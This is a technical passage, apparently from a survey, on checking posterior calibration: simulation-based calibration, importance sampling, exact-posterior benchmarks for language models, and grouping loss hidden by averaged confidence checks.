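The efficiency is N_eff divided by the number of draws. In the normal model with a measurement of 2.1, a posterior whose mean is 0.3 too high has an efficiency of about 84%, and a program that returns the prior has an efficiency of about 42%. The program that uses a prior variance of 100 instead of 1, an error that posterior SBC could not detect, also has an efficiency of about 42% if the tester computes the weights with the intended prior. If the reported standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 0.71, a few draws in the tails get very large weights, and the efficiency tends to zero as the number of draws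 grows.

Importance sampling can be very effective as a correction, but the benefit varies with the problem. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) tests a network on problems outside its training range. On problems with more data points than in training, importance sampling reduced the distance between the estimated and reference posteriors from 0.027 to 0.0013, and the whole procedure took a quarter of a second. On problems with more dimensions but not more data points, the distance fell only from 0.031 to 0.024, while a conventional sampler achieved 0.012 in about five minutes.

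A posterior with low efficiency can still be useful. If 20 independent parameters each have the 84% efficiency of the first example, their joint efficiency is about 3%, even though each parameter's own distribution may be accurate enough for the purpose.

Efficiency can also be high when part of the posterior is missing, because weights are computed only for the values the program draws. For the sampler that returns only positive values, all the weights are equal and the efficiency is 100%, although half of the posterior is missing. Dax and colleagues consider this unlikely for posterior networks, because training penalises them heavily for leaving out plausible values, and because unfamiliar data should degrade the whole posterior, not just one region. Their argument does not apply to samplers that move step by step and can get stuck.

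The table compares these checks with posterior SBC. All of them take the model as given.

| Check | What it needs | What it averages over | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local coverage test | A simulator and posteriors for thousands of simulated datasets | Simulated datasets that the regression treats as similar to the observation | Errors that cancel among neighbours, errors in how parameters vary together, faults outside the simulated range |
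| Local classifier test | The same, and a classifier close to optimal | Simulated datasets from which the classifier generalises | Differences the classifier fails to learn, faults outside the simulated range |
| Posterior SBC | A simulator and hundreds of refits that include the real data | New datasets simulated from the reported posterior | A wrong prior, regions the program never visits, errors that cancel |
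| Picchini's widened version | A simulator and a new approximation for the chosen region | New datasets simulated from the widened posterior | Errors that cancel within the region, faults of the original approximation that the new one does not share |
| Importance sampling | A likelihood and a reported density that can be computed | Only the program's draws for the real observation | Regions the program never visits |

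## What is lost when the generative model is unknown

According to Talts and colleagues, SBC assumes only that we have a generative model for the data. We aren't given one when a language model answers a user's question. Suppose a user writes that a patient has had a fever and a cough for four days and asks whether it is pneumonia, and the language model reports a 70% chance. To test that probability as SBC does, we would need a prior over the true answers, a simulator that produces prompts given the answer, a known true answer for each simulation, and posterior draws that we can recompute for new data.

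### The prior and the simulator

The prior is the share of patients who have pneumonia before we consider their symptoms. The posterior, the probability of pneumonia given the symptoms, can depend heavily on the prior, as an invented example shows. Suppose 80% of patients with pneumonia have a fever and 90% have a cough, compared with 40% and 30% of other patients, and that the two symptoms are independent within each group. In a general practice where 10% of patients have pneumonia, 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2% of patients have pneumonia and both symptoms, and 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 10.8% have both symptoms without pneumonia. The posterior for a patient with both symptoms is therefore 7.2/18 = 40%. In an emergency department where 30% of patients have pneumonia, the same calculation gives 72%.

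So the reported 70% is about right in the emergency department and 30 points too high in the general practice. The prompt doesn't include the patient's setting, and nobody has specified the mix of settings the questions come from. Without this prior, there is no agreed population to average over, so even the claim that 70% is right on average has no definite meaning.

A few language models are trained on data from a known prior. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes one that learns only from synthetic sequences. For each sequence, a program draws a new artificial language from a declared prior and generates the tokens from it. The best possible next-token prediction is then an average of the languages' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. We could test that model much as SBC tests a sampler, because the program can draw more languages and sequences. We can't test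 an ordinary language model this way, because the books and web pages it learns from weren't drawn from a known prior.

Even if we agreed on a population of patients, we would still have no simulator. A simulator would have to reproduce what users type, and what they leave out, about patients with and without pneumonia. The symptom frequencies above don't provide this, because a nurse and a worried parent describe the same fever differently, and people are more likely to write if the patient seems very ill. Without a simulator, we can't generate replicates of this prompt, so we can't find out how often the patient has pneumonia when a user writes exactly these words. Posterior SBC and the local tests are local because they use simulated datasets near the observation, and we wouldn't have those either.

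The language model itself can be used to fill the gap. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does this for the game of 20 Questions. The model plays the answerer for each candidate object, and its probability of replying "Yes" or "No" to a question serves as the likelihood in a reference posterior over the objects. For the patient, we could ask the model how often people with pneumonia have a fever. But any errors in the model's estimates carry over to the reference posterior. If the model put that figure at 50% instead of 80%, the reference for the general practice would be 29% instead of 40%, and the check would find no error in a model that reported 29%.

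### Known truths and refreshable draws

In SBC we know the true value because we choose it before simulating the data. The user, however, asks about the patient because they don't know the diagnosis. An X-ray may reveal it the next day, or nobody may ever find out, and until then we have no true value to rank.

A single diagnosis wouldn't show whether the reported probability is correct, because a diagnosis of pneumonia is compatible with a correct probability of 40%, 70% or 99%. For a yes-or-no unknown with ties broken at random, the ranks for a report of 70% are uniform over replicates only if 70% of the replicates have pneumonia. The rank test then amounts to counting diagnoses, and it needs many of them.

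A language model comes closer to providing posterior draws than to providing the other things lost when the generative model is unknown. For a yes-or-no question, one probability is a complete posterior, and we can draw from it by tossing a biased coin. The user can also add new evidence, such as a clear chest X-ray, and get a new probability in seconds.

It is less clear which probability to treat as the posterior, because the number depends on how we obtain it and how the prompt is worded. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a language model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can output this figure correctly but assign token probabilities to heads and tails that do not match it.

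Refreshing the posterior is also difficult, because the derivation of posterior SBC relies on the assumption that new data depend on the old data only through the unknown. A second temperature reading breaks this assumption, since a patient who had a fever yesterday is likely to have one today whatever the cause. To simulate a follow-up message, we would have to condition on the first message as well as the diagnosis.

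### Three partial substitutes

Labelled questions, such as 1,000 earlier messages with confirmed diagnoses, allow a calibration check averaged over the population the messages came from. The model can supply replicates by generating any number of further messages about such a patient, but it also generates the diagnosis for each one itself. Constructed tasks allow the full check, because someone writes the generator first and draws both the prompts and the true answers from it. However, these prompts may differ from the ones users write.

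| | Labelled questions | The model's own samples | Constructed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population to average over | The one that the questions came from | The model's own distribution | The declared prior |
| Replicates of one prompt | Rarely | Yes, generated by the model | Yes, for constructed prompts |
| Known truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| What a good result supports | Accuracy on average over similar questions | Agreement of the model with itself | Accuracy on single inputs from the generator |

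### Constructed tasks with exact posteriors

The symptom figures above define a small constructed task. If a program draws 1,000 patients for the general practice, about 180 will have both symptoms, and about 72 of those will have pneumonia. The program can turn each record into a prompt, and Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior, which is 40% for patients with both symptoms. Comparing the reported 70% directly with this 40% is a full input-conditional check and doesn't require ranks.

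*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task of this kind with clinical notes. The notes come from *SimSUM* (2024), a collection of artificial patient records based on a Bayesian network. The network gives the probabilities of each variable given the variables it depends on. A language model reads a note and estimates the chance that the patient has pneumonia or a common cold, and the network provides the reference probability.

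That reference is exact given the patient's record, but not necessarily given only the note. Sun and colleagues condition it on the recorded symptoms and health conditions, whereas the notes mention underlying respiratory conditions only occasionally, according to *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025). Suppose the reference is 30% for patients with asthma and 60% for otherwise similar patients without it, and that a given note doesn't mention asthma although half of the patients with that note have it. The right answer from the note alone is 45%, but the comparison counts this as a 15-point error for every such patient.

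In the simplest task, the prompt contains all the data. The model sees a table of earlier cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome, and estimates the probability of a positive outcome for a new case. This probability depends only on how many features are present. For each possible number of features present, the table has 50 cases, and the share with a positive outcome exactly matches the true probability. With no features or only one, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no consequential errors when they could reason before answering. With five features, errors appeared, and these models' errors came mainly from inaccurate probabilities.

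But the prompt doesn't state that only the number of features matters. Ten combinations have exactly two of the five features, and they share 50 rows, so a model that uses only exact matches has about five rows to work with. When Sun and colleagues rescored the five-feature answers against the frequency among exact matches, the average loss from wrong decisions fell by 25%. Some of the apparent error may therefore come from assuming a different generator, which is reasonable if none was declared.

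### Token probabilities compared with exact posteriors

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) compares token probabilities with exact posteriors over three states of a financial market (favourable, weakening and severe stress). Each of the 520 scenarios combines a prior over these states with evidence such as strong earnings or tight credit. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini answered each scenario five times with the code A, B or C, and Dixon recorded the probability of each code.

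These probabilities were poor when taken directly. A second paper on the same data, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026), gives a scenario in which the exact posterior for the favourable state was 94%, but GPT-4.1-mini put 97% on the weakening state. Dixon measures error by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69 or 1, depending on the base of the logarithm. The average divergence over the test scenarios was 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.15 for GPT-4o-mini.

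Dixon then used 240 scenarios to fit a map from the token probabilities to the exact posteriors. On 100 held-out scenarios, the average error after applying the map was 0.039 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.037 for GPT-4o-mini. In the scenario above, the map raised the probability of the favourable state from 3% to 81%, compared with an exact posterior of 94%. That remaining gap is a divergence of 0.02 or 0.03, again depending on the base of the logarithm, so an error of 0.04 is somewhat worse.

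The study also put a 90% set around each estimate, using another 100 scenarios to choose a radius large enough to contain the exact posterior in about 90% of them. On the test scenarios, the sets contained the exact posterior 94 times out of 100 for GPT-4.1-mini and 90 times for GPT-4o-mini. This coverage is good on average, but every set for a given model has the same radius, so the sets could cover all of 80 easy scenarios and only half of 20 hard ones and still reach 90%. A tester could check for this because the exact posteriors are known, although 100 scenarios are few to divide into groups.

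These results describe a language model and a fitted map together. Before the map was applied, the entropy of the token probabilities was uncorrelated with the spread of the exact posterior. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.74. More repeats would hardly have helped, because variation among the five repeats accounted for less than 2% of the squared error.

Part of the gap before the map may come from the instructions. The prompt asked for a single code and described the states in words, without the numerical likelihoods behind the exact posterior. A model that chose the most likely state with certainty would have followed these instructions perfectly and still had poor token probabilities. But this can't explain why GPT-4.1-mini favoured the wrong state in the scenario above.

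### Training on known probabilities

Because the generator of a constructed task is known, a system can also be trained on the probability of each answer, whereas a confirmed diagnosis provides only a yes or no. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) compares the two training signals on a flight recommendation task. Training on the outputs of an optimal Bayesian model produced nearly Bayesian behaviour, but training on the true answers did not.

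Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the reward 1 − (p̂ − p*)², where p̂ is the reported probability and p* the exact one. The mean squared error fell by 0.072 on the tables, 0.089 on the clinical notes and 0.130 on a weather task. These are large gains, but the model was trained separately for each kind of task it was tested on, so they don't show that learning to read tables improves estimates about patients.

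Other work trains models to sample from a distribution specified in the prompt. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues asked 12 models for one random number at a time from a named distribution with given parameters. They trained the models on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others, including a mixture with four peaks. Training with only random draws from the target worked about as well as training with the exact next-token probabilities. The distance between the models' samples and the target distribution typically fell by a factor of two to four.

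Some of this carried over to ordinary language. When asked repeatedly for a random city, animal or name, eight of the 12 models gave significantly more varied answers after either kind of training. Results were mixed when the models wrote multiple-choice questions and had to spread the correct answers evenly over A to D. Scores on arithmetic word problems fell substantially.

Baldelli and colleagues distinguish the ability to sample answers at a requested rate from calibrated uncertainty about the world, and Hu and colleagues also treat the two as separate kinds of calibration. A model could learn to answer "yes" in exactly 70% of samples when a prompt asks for 70%, but this would not enable it to determine whether a patient's chance of pneumonia is 70% or 40%.

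### From constructed tasks to the patient

Even if a model's probabilities are accurate on constructed tasks, we need several further premises to conclude that its 70% for the patient is accurate too.

We must first assume that the reference posterior was the right answer given the information in the prompt. The small pneumonia example meets this condition if the prompt states all the figures. The clinical notes may not meet it, because the reference posterior can depend on facts missing from the text. The tables meet it only if the model can work out which features matter.

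The inference also assumes that we obtain the probability in the same way during calibration and deployment. Dixon writes that the two must share the target, the class of evidence, the family of prompts, the grouping of phrases and the model. Even small differences can matter. In a test on 24 scenarios, Dixon found that estimates stayed within a preset margin after 94% of paraphrases for GPT-4.1-mini and all of them for GPT-4o-mini. Putting the evidence before the state definitions reduced these figures to 71% and 81%, respectively. The patient's question has different states, different evidence and free-text answers, so someone would also have to decide whether "chest infection" counts as pneumonia. We have no reason to expect a map fitted to market scenarios to work here, and fitting a new one would require exact posteriors for questions like the patient's.

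Another premise is that both tasks need the same ability. If the prompt supplies the base rate and symptom frequencies, the model only has to combine them. For the patient, it must also draw on what it learned in training for those figures. It could do the arithmetic perfectly but assume a base rate of 30% for a patient in the general practice, where the rate is lower, and report 72% instead of 40%. The clinical notes come closer to the real problem because they don't state the probabilities in the network. But a model trained on them may only learn the base rates of one artificial clinic. Sun and colleagues leave distinguishing such task-specific learning from a general improvement to future work.

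The inputs also differ. *SimSUM* describes its data as not intended to generalise to real clinical notes, and expert reviewers found the content generally plausible but the style unlike clinicians' writing. The patient's prompt resembles the *SimSUM* notes even less than real clinical notes do, since it is a short message from a user whose training is unknown.

Even if all these premises held, we could infer only the typical error on new prompts. We can measure the error on a constructed input by comparing the report with the exact answer, but we don't have the exact answer for a new prompt, so we have to assume that its error resembles those on the constructed inputs. The check is input-conditional for the constructed inputs, but the conclusion about the patient is again based on an average.

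The opposite inference, from failure on constructed tasks to failure elsewhere, needs fewer premises. Sun and colleagues call their benchmark a litmus test, and argue that a model that fails on a well-defined problem can't be expected to form accurate beliefs in a more complex setting. This argument is persuasive for tasks that require combining evidence in the prompt, but less so for familiar questions, because a model that misreads a table of 300 rows may still have learned from medical texts how often patients with a fever and a cough have pneumonia.

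By comparing many models, researchers can measure whether accuracy on constructed tasks predicts accuracy on ordinary questions. But ordinary questions have no exact posteriors, so the comparison has to use confirmed answers, which show accuracy only on average over a set of questions.

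## What averaged tests of language-model confidence miss

Researchers usually test a language model's confidence on ordinary questions by asking it thousands that have known answers and pooling the results. Some models do very well on these marginal checks.

### Good results on average

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 of these checks on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Two of their four datasets contain math problems (GSM8K at school level, OpenMathInstruct mostly at competition level), and two contain factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). They measured calibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error.

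Base models, which have only been through the first stage of training on text, were nearly all well calibrated when they answered directly, and their size made little difference. On OpenMathInstruct, for example, Qwen3-8B-Base had a calibration error of 0.017 with very short answers and 0.031 with full sentences, but 0.203 when it wrote out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought). Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often broke calibration too. The post-trained Qwen3-8B had an error of 0.126 with chain of thought.

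Nakkiran and colleagues attribute these results to how the models are trained. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on its main answer to certain questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would improve its predictions of the training text, so training should already have removed the error. This argument holds only if the model can tell how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. With chain of thought it often can't, because it hasn't solved the problem yet. The argument also doesn't apply to post-training with rewards or preferences, which no longer scores the model on predicting text.

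The resulting errors can be overconfidence or underconfidence. On GSM8K, base models that used chain of thought were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up well below 100% of their answers.

The explanation also implies that a base model should be calibrated on two datasets at once if it can easily tell which one a question comes from. More generally, training should remove calibration errors in any group of questions that the model can easily recognise. The explanation doesn't cover groups that are hard to recognise, or post-trained models. The 650 checks don't test calibration for groups within a dataset, because each check pools all the dataset's questions.

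### Three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared error of the confidence, so lower is better. It is the sum of the three parts introduced with the opening example: calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible noise. If μ(f) is the share of correct answers among all inputs with confidence f, the parts are, in that order:

E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f − μ(f))²] + E[(η(x) − μ(f))²] + E[η(x)(1 − η(x))]

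The cross terms vanish because η(x) averages to μ(f) over the inputs with confidence f, and Y averages to η(x) at each input.

A marginal check records only f and Y for each answer. These are enough to estimate μ(f), and therefore the calibration loss. They also determine the sum of the grouping loss and the noise, which is the average of μ(f)(1 − μ(f)), but not how much of that sum is grouping loss. In the opening example the sum is 0.1875, and the reliability diagram would look the same whether it was all noise or all grouping loss.

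The division also depends on what x includes. If x is only the question, what looks like noise may include variation in correctness that becomes predictable when the tester also reads the model's reasoning.

### Popularity, nationality and language

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) were the first to study grouping loss in generative language models, in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and estimated its confidence from the consistency of its repeated answers. The reliability diagram for all 5,000 was close to the diagonal. When they divided the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for Indians and Chinese people. Calibration was also worse for obscure people than for famous ones.

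Ordinary recalibration doesn't solve this problem. Chen and colleagues tried isotonic regression, which maps each confidence to a new one that fits the observed accuracy, without reversing the order of any two confidences. On questions about who composed a piece of music, it reduced Mistral-7B's calibration loss from 3.84 to 0.18 (in hundredths), but the estimated grouping loss rose from 0.95 to 1.14. For LLaMA-7B, the calibration loss fell from 25.56 to 0.16, while the grouping loss rose from 4.67 to 8.83. Grouping loss can rise because isotonic regression often gives several confidences the same new value, so more questions with different true probabilities share a confidence.

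They then used a decision tree to divide the questions into eight groups, based on the model's internal representation of each question, and fitted a separate isotonic regression in each group. This reduced the estimated grouping loss on the composer questions to 0.0 for Mistral-7B and 0.93 for LLaMA-7B. These estimates are lower bounds, so zero means only that the estimation method detected no remaining differences. Fitting a separate regression in each group had no advantage on two sets of open-ended questions, one of them medical.

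Language is another natural way to divide the questions. Suppose a service reports 80% confidence in each of 100 answers, 90 in English and 10 in Swahili, and gets 75 of the English answers and 5 of the Swahili ones right. Its confidence is calibrated overall but 30 points too high for Swahili speakers. Stating confidence in words such as "probably" could add to the problem, since the meaning of such words varies between languages.

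### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Even calibration within each topic can hide large errors. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) had Qwen3-8B reason about each question and answer it. In a separate prompt, they asked the same model whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of "True" relative to "False" as the initial confidence score. They then adjusted these scores to be approximately calibrated within each topic.

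Among held-out questions on computer security, the answers with a corrected confidence of 70–80% looked well calibrated. But the accuracy depended heavily on whether the model had seriously considered more than one answer in its reasoning:

| Reasoning | Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers several plausible answers | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Does not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |
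| All | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The counts of 34 and 87 follow from the published percentages. The calibration loss for these 87 answers is about 0.0002. The grouping loss is at least 0.39 × 0.247² + 0.61 × 0.159², or about 0.039, roughly 200 times the calibration loss.

Fedorova and colleagues defined such groups by writing ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, retracts an earlier claim or checks a step independently. A second language model, Gemma4-31B, answered them from the reasoning text alone, without seeing the original question or the correct answer. The reasoning only has to be statistically related to the errors in the first model's confidence, even if it doesn't faithfully describe how that model reached its answer.

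They then applied a standard multicalibration algorithm to the topic and reasoning groups together:

1. For every group g and confidence value v, find u, the share of correct answers among the inputs in g with confidence v.
2. Calculate the patch value, P(f = v and x in g) · (v − u)².
3. Take the combination with the highest patch value and change the confidence of its inputs from v to u.
4. Repeat until the calibration error in every group is within a set tolerance, which is looser for smaller groups.

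Each correction reduces the Brier score by exactly its patch value. In the opening example, the model reported 75% for all capitals and citations. Citations made up half of the questions and 50% of them were right, so their patch value is 0.5 × 0.25² = 0.03125. The capitals have the same patch value. Together, the two corrections reduce the Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.125, removing all 0.0625 of the grouping loss between the two topics. When groups overlap, correcting one can miscalibrate another, so the algorithm has to keep checking.

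Adding groups can also make the result worse. Fedorova and colleagues construct an example with three equally common types of question, whose true accuracies are 100%, 0% and 60% and whose confidences are 20%, 80% and 20%. If the only group contains the first two types, the algorithm ends with confidences of 100%, 0% and 20%. If the tester adds a group of all questions, the first and third types together have the highest patch value, and the algorithm moves both from 20% to 80%. All three types then have a confidence of 80%, and the algorithm stops because the remaining errors are within the example's loose tolerance. The Brier score is 0.32, compared with 0.13 without the extra group.

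So whether reasoning groups help has to be tested. The table gives the Brier scores for 14,609 held-out answers. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests in many subjects, and TriviaQA and PopQA consist of questions with short factual answers.

| Confidence corrected by | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Confidence alone | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
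| Topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning to topic | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

The second row is ordinary marginal recalibration, which accounts for 65% to 86% of the total improvement. The raw scores were so poor that a reliability diagram would have shown most of the avoidable error. But the recalibrated scores still contained substantial error that a diagram would not show. On MMLU-Pro, the Brier score fell by another 0.045 when the algorithm used topic and reasoning. Nearly all of that drop must have been grouping loss, because marginal recalibration leaves little calibration loss.

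Adding the reasoning groups had no consistent effect on calibration within topics. Reasoning alone worked better than topic alone on every benchmark except PopQA. PopQA asks about many obscure subjects, and the model got only 21% of its answers right. Much cruder features, such as the length of the reasoning and the frequency of words like "perhaps", also reduced the Brier score, but by less.

### When the mix of questions changes

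Opposite errors cancel only for a particular mix of inputs. In the computer security example, the model considered several answers for 39% of the questions. This share may rise if a deployed system receives harder questions. The next table assumes that accuracy and confidence within each group stay the same.

| Share of answers with several candidates | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
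| 10% | 76.3% | 86.5% |
| 39% (as tested) | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| 60% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| 80% | 75.8% | 58.1% |

At 80%, the average confidence is almost unchanged but nearly 18 points too high. Monitoring it wouldn't reveal the problem, and the original reliability diagram would still look good. A system that reported 50% for the first group and 91% for the second would stay calibrated in every row.

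Assuming constant accuracy within groups may be too optimistic. Harder questions could make the model more likely both to consider several answers and to choose the wrong one.

Fedorova and colleagues tested larger changes by fitting the corrections on one benchmark and applying them to another. The worst results came from corrections fitted on PopQA, where the model was right 21% of the time, and applied to MMLU, where it was right 83% of the time. Marginal recalibration raised the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.439, and correction by topic raised it to 0.432. Correction by reasoning gave 0.240, about as good as no correction. In all twelve transfers between benchmarks, correcting by topic and reasoning together worked better than correcting by topic alone, and in eleven of them correcting by reasoning alone worked better still. The link between the model's reasoning and its errors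 was therefore more stable than the link between topic and errors. Calibration data from the target benchmark still gave better results in every case. On MMLU, for example, it gave a Brier score of 0.112.

### Mapping errors without named groups

These group-conditional checks depend on someone choosing the right groups, or at least the right questions about the reasoning. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead estimate the miscalibration field δ(x) = η(x) − f(x) directly from the inputs, confidences and outcomes.

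For each graded answer, they calculate the residual r = y − f. A single residual tells us very little, but an average over similar inputs estimates the local error:

δ̂(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The weight K is 1 for an identical input and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by σ. Suppose an input has three neighbours with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and residuals −0.8, −0.7 and 0.3. The estimate is (−0.8 − 0.35 + 0.15)/2 = −0.5, so the model appears to be badly overconfident there. In practice the average includes many more neighbours.

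The function φ is a small neural network that determines which inputs count as similar. It converts the language model's internal representation of the prompt into 128 numbers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train φ to maximise the average of δ̂(x)². Separating overconfident inputs from underconfident ones increases this average, because when they are neighbours their residuals cancel and δ̂ is close to zero.

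This objective is flawed because the network could move every input far from all the others, so that each estimate would just equal that input's own residual. Training therefore penalises any input whose weights add up to less than 20.

The first test of the method used 10,000 artificial points in three clusters, where the true errors in the reported confidence were known. When the reported confidence was 50%, for example, the true probability was 27% in one cluster, 50% in another and 73% in the third, yet the reliability diagram for all the points looked nearly perfect. The method estimated the errors without using the cluster labels, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors on held-out points. In a second test, where the errors varied like a wave across the inputs, the estimates were less accurate when the errors were small and changed direction quickly.

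Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to twelve base models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families on four benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, the medical exam questions of MedMCQA, and HH-RLHF, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. They looked at two regions of the held-out data, one where δ̂ was below −0.05 and one where it was above 0.05. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, the smoothed calibration error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. In these pairs, the worse region contained 41% of the test inputs on average.

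For Qwen3-8B, the excess was 0.132 on HH-RLHF, in a region containing 36% of the inputs, but only 0.002 on MedMCQA. In several model families, the larger models' estimated errors varied more across inputs.

The results for these base models do not necessarily contradict the good results of Nakkiran and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the token probabilities of the answer letters, and their prompts contained no examples. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled open-ended answers after showing the model five examples. Neither study tested whether confidence estimated from sampled answers also hides regional errors.

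An excess error in one region doesn't prove that a marginal check missed something. Suppose a model is 10 points overconfident whenever it reports more than 50%, which is half the time, and is well calibrated otherwise. Its overall calibration error is 0.05 and its error in the bad region is 0.10, so the excess is 0.05, but a reliability diagram would show the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore compared their corrections with isotonic regression, which can only correct errors that depend on the confidence. Isotonic regression improved overall calibration, but its effect in the two regions was less consistent, and it often worsened calibration on inputs that were already well calibrated. Correcting each confidence with δ̂ reduced the error in both regions. This comparison is better evidence of hidden error than the size of the excess.

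### Whether the bad regions are just noise

Anyone who searches through enough groups will find some where the model did badly by chance. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of being right on every question, and a tester divides the questions into 1,000 groups of 20. The model will get half or fewer of the answers right in about 14 of the groups.

Researchers usually guard against chance findings by identifying the groups with one part of the data and measuring their errors on another. A group that looked bad only by chance will usually look normal on the new data. All three studies of hidden error used held-out data, so the Brier score reductions in the table above can't come from fitting noise in the calibration set.

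Fedorova and colleagues picked the computer security example from the held-out results, so it needs more care. If considering several answers made no difference to accuracy, a split as uneven as 17 of 34 and 48 of 53 would happen about once in 30,000 tries. With 39 topics, ten questions about the reasoning and ten ranges of confidence on MMLU, they had at most 3,900 comparisons to pick from, so we would expect about 0.13 splits like this by chance. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is less certain. Luck tends to exaggerate striking examples, and the 50% accuracy comes from only 34 answers, so its standard error is almost nine percentage points.

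A minimum group size also helps. In their map of the errors within each topic, Fedorova and colleagues leave a cell blank if it has fewer than 20 answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's penalty has a similar purpose, but it applies to the neighbourhood of each input, not the final regions. For Gemma-3-1B on MMLU-Pro, they report an excess error of 0.110 in a region with 0.7% of the test data, or only about eight answers. Calibration error can't be negative, so chance variation in such a small sample tends to make it look too large.

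Larger minimum neighbourhood sizes also hide more errors. The penalty applies to training batches of 1,024 inputs, so it favours neighbourhoods with at least 2% of the data. Averaging over that many inputs would mostly hide a severe error that affects one input in a thousand.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also reran their whole procedure 20 times for each of six combinations of model and benchmark, shuffling the outcomes in the training and validation data. They still measured the errors against the real test outcomes.

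| Model and benchmark | Excess error, real outcomes | Excess error, shuffled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| Ministral-3-14B, HH-RLHF | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MedMCQA | 0.084 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| Ministral-3-3B, HH-RLHF | 0.049 | 0.000 |

The real outcomes gave a larger excess than the shuffled outcomes every time, which is strong evidence that the method finds more than noise. But for Qwen3-8B, the excess from shuffled outcomes was 0.063, which is almost half the excess from real outcomes and above the 0.06 threshold that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use to identify substantial hidden structure.

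Such results have been attributed to random fluctuations, but they may have another cause. A shuffled outcome is unrelated to the confidence, so the expected residual at x is the overall share of positive outcomes minus f(x). This residual still varies with confidence, and the network can learn to separate high-confidence inputs from low-confidence ones. Some of the excess may then be error that a reliability diagram would also show. A stricter test would shuffle outcomes only among inputs with similar confidence, which would preserve marginal calibration and remove only the hidden error.

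The method is at least reproducible. Repeating the training from different random starting points on the same six combinations produced estimated fields with average correlations of 0.81 to 0.98. These six were chosen because the first analysis found moderate or high variation there, so the checks provide less evidence about the other 42.

Held-out data can confirm that a model's confidence is poorly calibrated on a group of inputs someone has already found, but it can't show that there are no other such groups. It also comes from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover the kinds of questions that users ask but that are missing from the benchmark.

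The direct evidence of hidden error comes from fairly small models with public weights. Fedorova and colleagues tested only Qwen3-8B, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA, Mistral and Mixtral models from 2023. None tested a leading commercial model of 2026. The decomposition of the Brier score applies to any model, but researchers have to measure grouping loss separately for each model, source of confidence and set of questions.

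## Why labelled data cannot certify one input without assumptions

The errors in the previous section were averages over dozens or thousands of graded answers. A user has a single prompt, and probably nobody has sent those exact words before. Grading the one answer would hardly help, just as a single diagnosis couldn't test the 70% estimate for pneumonia. At the usual 5% significance level, one right answer rules out only true probabilities below 5%, and one wrong answer rules out only those above 95%.

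Forecasters in other fields have the same problem. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, study forecasts of quantities such as the demand for groceries. They point out that datasets usually have one outcome per context, which doesn't show how outcomes are distributed in that context.

### What η(x) means when the answer is fixed

Many questions have one right answer that never changes. If a model always gives the same reply to such a question, η(x) is 1 or 0. An input-conditional check then accepts only a confidence of 100% for a right reply and 0% for a wrong one. A model that reports 75% every time is off by 25 points when its reply is right and by 75 when it is wrong, even if it gets exactly 75% of the questions right. Passing the check on every question therefore requires distinguishing all the right replies from the wrong ones.

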